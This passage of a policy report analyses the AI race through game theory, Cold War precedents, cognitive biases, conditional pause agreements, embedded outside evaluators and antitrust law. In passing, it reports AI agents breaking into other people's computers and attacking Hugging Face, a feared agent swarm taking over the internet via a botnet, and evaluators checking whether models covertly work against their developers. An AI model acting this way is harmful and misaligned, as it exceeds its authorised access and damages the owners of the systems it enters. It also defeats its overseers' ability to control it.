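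Playing the same person repeatedly also encourages cooperation, but less reliably than the theory of repeated games might suggest. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas in 2018 and found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but many still defect. Cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile even for players who are quite unsure what the other player will do.

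In the game from the start of the report, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. But suppose a player thinks the rival is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until somebody defects. Cooperating until the rival defects is then better than always defecting only if the chance of another round is at least 60 per cent. If an exploited player loses 2 points instead of earning 0, this threshold rises to about 71 per cent, while the equilibrium threshold stays at 50. Fear of exploitation can therefore stop two players from cooperating even when another round is likely enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

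Starting with small stakes reduces the fear of being exploited. In experiments where pairs played two rounds, they earned the most when about a third of the total stakes came in the first round and the rest in the second. Players risked little in the first round, and if their partner cooperated, they had a reason to trust that partner with more in the second.

### From online players to chief executives

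Small sums are the most obvious difference between these games and an AI race, but they may not be the most important one. On *Friend or Foe?*, prizes ran from $200 to $16,400. About 55 per cent of contestants chose "friend" when less than $3,000 was at stake, and a slightly smaller share did for larger prizes. This suggests that results from experiments that pay a few pounds may hold for larger sums, though prizes in the thousands are weak evidence about a market worth trillions. The findings don't all come from students either, since Liberman and her colleagues also tested pilots.

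A bigger difference is how much executives can see. In the AI race experiment, both players saw each other's choice, score and accumulated risk after every round, while the head of an AI company sees far less of what rivals are doing. If executives respond to rivals as the participants seem to have done, they will be responding partly to things their rivals didn't do. For example, a rival that releases a model after a year of careful testing can look as though it has cut corners.

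The experiment also differs from AI development in who bears the risk. A player who finished second could not suffer a setback, so in the group with a 90 per cent maximum it could be safer to stay half a step behind a reckless rival than to win. A company that lets a reckless rival go first is not protected from a catastrophe that harms everyone. The experiment left out harm to other people, and the players could not talk, sign an agreement or appeal to a government.

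Executives also answer to boards and investors, and they have dealt with each other for years. Longer relationships and the chance to talk should make them more cooperative than strangers on the internet, while a prize that might be decisive should make them less so. The 56 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI company would cut corners. The tendency to match what others do is more likely to carry over to executives, because it appears in many different games. But historical cases are a better guide to how leaders judge their rivals when much more is at stake.

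## Why do leaders fear being the only one to hold back?

Leaders fear holding back alone because they expect a rival to carry on and believe they could not recover from falling behind. Either belief can be mistaken. In the late 1950s, Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. A decade later, the United States gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly built more but gained no decisive advantage.

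The harm from being exploited matters as much as the chance of it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a stag hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day. He may chase a rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts the other hunters. If a player who cooperates alone in the earlier stag hunt loses 10 points instead of earning 0, the trust a player needs before cooperating rises from about 33 per cent to about 85 per cent.

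A player who can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. Jervis cites the American debate about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two camps could have agreed about what the Soviet Union would do and still disagreed about whether to wait.

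AI companies differ in the same way. Google could live on its other businesses for years if its models fell behind. A company that depends on selling the best model, or on investors who expect it to have one, would have less time to catch up.

### How precautions come to look like threats

Jervis's *spiral model* explains how two peaceful rivals can end up as enemies. It starts from the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose the leaders of two countries want only to keep what they have. One side buys weapons in case the other attacks. Its leaders know the weapons are for defence and assume the other side knows this too. But the other side sees the weapons and not the motive, so it buys some of its own. The first side reasons that a peaceful neighbour would have had nothing to fear, concludes that this one must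 be planning an attack, and buys more.

Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, used this reasoning before the Senate in 1949. He said that any country claiming the new NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them.

In AI, a precaution against rivals often means adding computing power or training models faster. Anthropic argues that it has to stay at the frontier to study the dangers there, but its rivals see a competitor with a better model. If they speed up in response, Anthropic's leaders may conclude that those rivals never cared about safety.

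The spiral model can also mislead. British leaders in the 1930s thought misunderstandings of this kind had helped to cause the First World War. Jervis believes this made them too ready to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast the spiral model with the *deterrence model*, in which concessions convince an aggressor that the other side is weak. A leader has to judge whether a rival is frightened or aggressive before choosing between threats and concessions, because threatening a frightened rival makes things worse, as does conceding to an aggressive one.

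### Why the suspicious adviser sounds convincing

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) imagine a leader with two advisers, a hawk who distrusts the other side and a dove who wants to cooperate. They argue that common errors of judgement make the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants.

One such error is to explain what people do by their character and overlook the pressure they are under. In a well-known experiment by Jones and Harris, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. They judged the writers' real opinions largely by the essays, even when they knew that the writers had not chosen which side to argue. With an opponent's good deeds the error reverses, and people assume that circumstances forced them. A rival's new model is then proof that it is reckless, while its pause proves only that it had no choice. (OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke into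 other people's computers did have such an explanation, so the suspicious reading is sometimes correct.)

*Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In a study by Maoz and colleagues, Israeli Jews rated their own government's peace plan lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it. Some wariness is sensible, since a rival presumably gains from whatever it proposes, but it might also lead executives at Google or OpenAI to reject a slowdown plan from Anthropic that they would accept from a neutral author.

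People also mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 to part with it, while people who could choose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.50. In a negotiation, each side feels its own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains. If the same ratio of about two to one held for AI companies, an executive who gave up six weeks would want a rival to give up twelve before the deal felt fair, and the rival would likewise want the executive to give up twice as much. Kahneman and Renshon add that people especially regret trusting someone who then betrays them, which makes them reluctant to take the risk.

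Leaders who plan only for the worst case can also overlook how restraint might make it less likely. In the 1970s, Israeli hawks opposed returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt because the land would be valuable in a war. But returning it could make war less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that returning the land raises Israel's chance of losing a war, if one occurs, from 10 to 20 per cent but lowers the chance of war from 60 to 20 per cent. The overall chance of a lost war falls from 6 to 4 per cent. An executive makes the same mistake by considering only how bad it would be to slow down while a rival races, because slowing down may affect whether the rival races.

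The journalist Matthew Continetti objected that doves make these errors just as often. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), he argued that hawks take an enemy's hostility at face value and doves do the same with its docility. Kahneman and Renshon's claim is modest. They noticed the pattern by chance while listing known biases, found no deep reason for it, and relied on experiments that did not involve conflict. They also accept that nobody can prove a bias was behind a particular decision. Consulting more people may not reduce these biases much. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) describes three large experiments in which groups were as prone to them as individuals.

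### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence analysts soon projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

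President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because photographs from secret spy flights showed no such build-up. He could not publish the photographs without revealing the flights. By September 1961, pictures from new spy satellites had largely settled the question. The Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to launch, probably four, while the United States had dozens.

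The United States built a large lead in missiles partly because it wrongly feared that it was behind. Kennedy's government built 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after learning that the gap was imaginary. The Soviet Union lost more from its bluff than it gained in prestige, because the bluff helped provoke an American build-up that left it far behind. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up, which brought both countries close to nuclear war. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Nobody can know whether it would have built fewer if Americans had judged it correctly in 1957, but the sequence is what the spiral model predicts.

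### The weapons that Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stockpile. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

After signing the treaty, the Soviet Union enormously expanded its existing biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

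The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons first, even though a pessimist would have been right to expect that the Soviet Union would not follow. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had limited military value for a country with nuclear weapons, which could deter any kind of attack. The United States saved money and helped bring about a treaty that made biological weapons illegitimate, though it faced a danger whose size it did not know. The Soviet Union paid for a huge arsenal that it never used in a war, and an accident in its weapons program killed some of its own citizens.

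Nixon was sincere about ending the American biological weapons programme, but Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were only hiding theirs. Kahneman and Renshon write that people tend to overestimate how clearly others can see their intentions. An AI company that slows down may likewise expect its rivals to believe it, when they think it is still training models in secret.

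The case is a better precedent for giving up one dangerous practice than for leaving the race. Nixon gave up a weapon he hardly needed and kept the ones that protected the country. An AI company that stopped developing frontier models would give up its main product and have nothing comparable to fall back on.

### Judging a rival in the dark

Secrecy made both cases possible by letting one Soviet government look stronger than it was and a later one look more peaceful than it was. Jervis thinks inspection can relieve immediate fears when each side is ready to cooperate if the other does, although inspectors can't guarantee what a rival will want later.

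Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. A satellite photo of a data centre does not show how capable the models inside are. If a rival releases nothing for six months, it may be struggling, testing carefully or using a much stronger model internally. Companies also have reasons to advertise progress to investors and keep quiet about setbacks, so an executive who relies on announcements will tend to overestimate the competition.

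### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Some of OpenAI's researchers later grew alarmed at the company's pace and left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but each added another strong competitor to the race.

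Whether the argument is sound depends on how the new competitor changes the risk. Suppose a careful company thinks disaster is 10 per cent likely if it builds the technology first and 20 per cent likely if its rival does. If it stays out, the rival wins and the risk is 20 per cent. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15 per cent. But joining may also make both companies rush. If rushing adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk, the careful company has made disaster more likely by joining.

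The case for joining also depends on the rival being able to build the technology. If the rival has only an even chance of ever succeeding, staying out leaves a risk of 10 per cent. Joining raises this to at least 12.5 per cent, because the careful company may build something that nobody else would have built.

Finally, the company has to be right that it is more careful. Kahneman and Renshon cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better teachers than average at their institution. In another study they cite, people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, although about a third of such businesses succeed. If the founders of AI companies overrate their own caution in the same way, joining adds to the hurry without bringing the supposed benefit.

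The argument can be an excuse even when it is true. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people suppress the guilt that would normally stop them from doing harm. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he describes people who make their conduct look good by comparing it with something worse, and people who blame outside pressure for what they do. An executive who says that competition leaves no choice and that a rival would be less careful may be doing both.

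A leader who takes this argument seriously should be able to name the worse rival and say what evidence would change their mind. If that rival falls behind or turns out to be careful, and the leader finds another one to fear, the argument is probably no longer the reason for the decision.

### How talk of a race can help to create one

Leaders form their views of rivals partly from what politicians, investors and other executives say. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both an AI race and talk of one could be dangerous. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

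Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he argues that the race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies, and that many people who promote the story of a race with China profit from it through investments or lighter regulation.

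Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Politicians also invoke competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

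Such talk could start a real race by making each side expect the other to defect. It can also weaken people on the other side who favour restraint. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American government's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. An executive who says publicly that no company can slow down alone may have a similar effect, because rivals will take it as a sign that the executive's own company won't slow down.

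The evidence that talk has sped up the race is thin. The research mostly documents who tells the story and who benefits, and the Shanghai remark is one anecdote, in an article whose author works with Ó hÉigeartaigh. A review of the literature on an "AI cold war" by He and Heeks found that many writers make the same criticism, that the story reinforces itself, but their agreement doesn't measure the effect. The companies would also have had plenty of commercial reasons to compete even if nobody had called it a race.

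### Would the leader stop if the rivals did?

In 1903 a British officer considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He worked out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he concluded that Britain should build it. Jervis points out that the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build one.

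Asking a leader whether they would stop if their rivals were certain to stop can separate fear from greed, but only if the question makes clear whether the rivals would still stop if the leader did not.

| Game | Would stop if rivals stop whatever the leader does | Would stop if rivals stop only if the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes |
| Chicken | No | Yes |
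| Deadlock | No | No |

A leader who would stop in both cases is racing only out of fear. One who would stop only in the second case wants a deal but would be tempted to cheat on it, so greed plays a part. One who would not stop in either case prefers the race.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought so. His answer suggests that he is not in a deadlock, but it does not rule out greed. The promise was also easy to make, because nobody could guarantee him that everyone else would pause.

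Direct evidence about what AI executives believe consists mostly of public statements like this one. No published survey or interview study seems to have put either question to the heads of frontier developers. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts, including staff at AI companies, but asked what companies should do, not what they would do if their rivals stopped. According to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Former employees like Coxon can describe how the companies behaved, but they can't say how the leaders would answer these questions.

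Leaders' actions after a feared rival drops out are better evidence of their motives than what they say. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else stayed. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalls that his colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. Others hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

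## How could companies make their restraint depend on their rivals' restraint?

A company could promise to hold back only if its rivals do, threaten to speed up again if they cheat, and let outsiders check that it is keeping its promise. So far, frontier developers have tried only outside checks, and only partially. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access, mainly to study safety rather than the speed of development. No two developers have announced a deal under which each slows down if the other does.

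### Promises that wait for enough signatures

An *assurance contract* binds each signer only when enough others have signed. Crowdfunding works this way, since backers pay nothing unless a project reaches its target.

Suppose four developers each choose whether to race or hold back. As in the earlier example with two companies, each loses 100 points in a catastrophe. Every company that races takes 2 points of market position from every company that holds back, so racing leaves a company's market position 6 points better than holding back would, whatever its three rivals do. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of companies racing, and two sets of invented figures for that risk produce two different games.

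| Companies racing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the stag hunt | 2% | 10% | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Risk in the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% |

In both games, each company expects to lose 18 points if everyone races and 2 if everyone holds back. In the stag hunt, a company that holds back alone expects to lose 16 + 6 = 22 points, 4 more than if it raced with the rest, so no company wants to go first.

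Now suppose each company can sign a promise to hold back once all four have signed, and may race until then. With three signatures, all four are still racing and each expects −18, just as if nobody had signed. The fourth signature raises that to −2. A company can't end up worse off by signing here, and it doesn't have to trust the others beforehand, because the contract removes the 4-point loss from being the first to hold back.

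In the stag hunt, the contract then holds without enforcement. A company that secretly races gains 6 points in position but raises the risk to 10 per cent, so it expects −4 instead of −2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that cheats alone raises the risk only to 6 per cent, so it expects 0 instead of −2. All four companies would gladly sign, but each would then be tempted to cheat. A penalty of more than 2 points would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every cheat. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8 points.

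Requiring all four companies to sign gives each one a veto, including any that prefers the race. If three signatures are enough for the agreement to take effect, no single company can block it. In the prisoner's dilemma, three companies that hold back while a fourth races expect −8 each, which is far better than −18. But the fourth expects 0, so each company would rather be the one that doesn't sign, and they may all wait for the others to sign.

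The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, had a threshold of this kind. It took effect in 2005, after Russia's ratification pushed the members' share of the industrialised world's emissions above the required level, even though the United States had refused to join. But the threshold couldn't make members comply. Canada later missed its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would leave, and faced no penalty.

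### The conditional promise that Anthropic has made

Anthropic came closest to a conditional offer of restraint in June 2026. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but only once somebody has built systems that can verify a pause. It also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Its own promise specifies none of these, so rivals have no agreement they could sign to bring it into force.

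Fortune (2026) doubted that the leading companies would agree to a joint pause while three of them were preparing to sell shares to the public. That doubt is about greed, and a contract that protects companies from the risk of pausing first gives a company that wants to keep growing no reason to pause.

The same doubt applies to the best-known attempt at a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. An assurance contract would have dealt with that fear, but some labs may not have wanted to stop. Amodei has since written that a pause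 made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

### The threat to race again

Once companies are holding back, each can threaten to speed up if a rival breaks its promise to do the same. The threat lowers T, the reward for racing alone, because the other companies would soon race too. It works only if they discover the cheating quickly, as Fudenberg and Koh show with their model of hidden capabilities.

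Rivals also have to believe the threat. In the four-company prisoner's dilemma, a company that catches one rival racing gains 6 points in position by racing too and adds only 4 points of risk, so it would carry out the threat. In a game of chicken, the second company to race adds more danger than its gain in position is worth, so a company that cheats can guess that the others won't race in response.

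False accusations are the other difficulty. Suppose monitors have a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly accusing each of the four companies. If a single reported violation freed everyone to race forever, the deal would have about a 46 per cent chance of collapsing within three years without anyone having cheated. If the companies instead raced for a limited period and then returned to the deal, a mistake would do less damage, but the punishment for real cheating would also be weaker.

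OpenAI and Anthropic have written safety policies that let them become less careful in response to a careless rival but offer a careful rival nothing in return. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's February 2026 policy likewise lets it continue development if a competitor is close behind.

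### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a way for companies to start checking on each other. He had concluded that safety spending was no longer enough because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

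By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training and research would continue. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models.
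2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei asked governments to require other companies to match it. He did not promise in September that Anthropic would slow down by itself. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislation is pending, and that permanent evaluators will make this go better.

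A company can let inspectors in before its rivals do without slowing down, though it gives up some secrecy. Inspection changes what its rivals believe it is doing. In a stag hunt, that may be enough to persuade them to hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma it matters only if the inspectors' findings have consequences. Anthropic learns nothing about its rivals by admitting inspectors itself, so the step supports mutual restraint only if others copy it.

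Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Of the three, only Altman committed his company to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

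Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would make mutual restraint harder to check, because rivals can't see unreleased models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic's lead is a practical obstacle even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a deal that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front, so a company in second place could reasonably ask for something in return.

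### Are the evaluators in place?

Evaluators have started work at both companies, but OpenAI's have much less access than an employee.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture to assess it. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the assessment, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it.

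METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a better test of the idea. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

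OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests.
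- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

At least two of these are pilots with an end date. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot lasting six weeks. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

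Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

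Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks giving evaluators full access is risky even for a well-meaning company, because it has intellectual property to protect. This is a particular problem for mutual restraint because, to judge how fast a company is moving, an evaluator needs to see its training methods and its use of computing power, which are the things it most wants to keep from competitors.

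METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is better placed than most to compare them. But the two companies have not announced any arrangement for METR to tell each whether the other is keeping a promise about speed, and OpenAI hasn't made such a promise.

### Showing rivals the models and the computers

Companies could tell each other about new models directly. A simple rule would require each developer to announce a model and its test results within 30 days of finishing its training. That would shorten the time in which a company could benefit from cheating. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar with Mythos. In November, OpenAI published data on changes over time in its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign.

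A company can still test its model half-heartedly and report a weak result. Accurate disclosure is also risky, because a developer that learns it is about to lose may sprint, as Tan predicts for the end of a race.

Monitoring computing power would not depend on test results. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, so a monitor could count each company's chips and record what they are doing. Recording what they are doing is much harder than counting them. Suppose a company with a million chips tells monitors that it uses them all to serve customers and do safety work. If it secretly diverts 5 per cent of them for 90 days, it gets as much computing as a 100,000-chip run lasting 45 days. A monitor who saw only totals would have to notice a 5 per cent error to detect the run.

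Anthropic writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs have many other uses. It says the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles proves that verification can work, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build. A critic at the Council on Foreign Relations calls the proposal an extremely complex process of AI arms control. Even perfect monitoring of chips would miss progress that comes from better methods.

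Some companies can already see part of a rival's computing use. Anthropic rents a large number of chips from Google, so Google may notice a big change in how much computing Anthropic uses. Google would need Anthropic's consent to use that knowledge to police a deal, and Anthropic has no similar way to see Google's computing use.

### Pausing together after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that a test result should trigger a pause. As Felstead summarises their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

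In one version each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In another the companies sign a formal agreement. A third has each company contract separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. (The more binding versions raise the legal problems that the next section covers.)

The scheme reduces what a developer loses by finding a problem. Today a developer that discovers a dangerous capability and stops loses ground to rivals who haven't looked. If they have to stop too, it risks less by looking harder. But the most advanced model will usually fail the tests first, and rivals with weaker models could keep working until theirs are similarly capable. A leader with a three-month advantage might lose most of it in a three-month pause, which gives it a reason to prefer easy tests.

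Developers have not adopted the scheme, though the delay of Mythos and the summer's break-ins gave them two occasions to try it. In both cases, rivals had not agreed beforehand to stop too.

### Letting rivals do the checking

Musk has proposed that rivals review each other's models. Competitors have the skill to find flaws and a motive to look for them, so a clean report from a rival would be unusually convincing. But they also have a motive to exaggerate the flaws, and they might copy what they see. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources among the ways labs could reduce catastrophic risk together.

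In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried this on a small scale by running their own alignment tests on each other's models and publishing the results. The models were already on sale, so the tests didn't show either company what the other was developing. A deal about speed would require that information.

American nuclear power companies went further after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and set up an institute whose inspections include engineers from other plants. Each company knew that another accident anywhere could threaten them all. But most were local monopolies, so they had little to gain from a neighbour's secrets. AI companies also fear a disaster that would hurt them all, but they compete for the same customers.

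### Joining the winner or sharing the prize

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

A promise like this could let a leader slow down. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the strongest team cuts safety precautions because the runner-up could overtake it. If the runner-up has promised to help instead, the leader can use its advantage to take more precautions. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so no rival can count on its help. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the condition.

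Other proposals keep the companies separate and divide the profits. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The effect on a race depends on who receives the money. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two companies, each expects −2 if both hold back and −10 if both race.

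| What a lone racer does with 2 of its 5 points | Race alone (T) | Hold back alone (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | −1 | −11 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Gives them to the public | −3 | −11 | Stag hunt |
| Pays them to its rival | −3 | −9 | Holding back is always better |

Paying the rival does more because it reduces both greed and fear. In this example, any payment above 1 point, a fifth of what the racer gains, is enough. But a company that had won a decisive lead might be too powerful for a court to make it pay. The companies would also have to agree on how much of the winner's profit came from racing.

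Shareholdings already have a little of this effect. Google became a shareholder in Anthropic in 2023, and court filings in 2025 put its stake at 14 per cent, so it recovers a small part of what it loses when Anthropic does well. But the stake is below the 20 per cent that the example requires, and Anthropic has no matching share of Google's gains.

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It replaced the cap with ordinary shares in its 2025 restructuring.

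## Does competition law allow rivals to agree to slow down?

American competition law lets AI companies warn each other about threats and test each other's models, but an agreement to develop more slowly looks much like the cartels the law forbids. No court is known to have ruled on such an agreement between AI companies. Each company is still free to slow down on its own.

### Why the law distrusts restraint

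Price competition is often a prisoner's dilemma for sellers. Two bakeries would both earn more if both kept their prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other, so both charge less and customers benefit. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects customers by forbidding sellers to escape the dilemma by agreeing not to compete. A deal to produce less is as bad for customers as a deal on price, because scarcity pushes prices up. If AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, customers get worse models than they would have under competition.

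Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without asking about purpose or effect. These include fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up markets and limiting output. They judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

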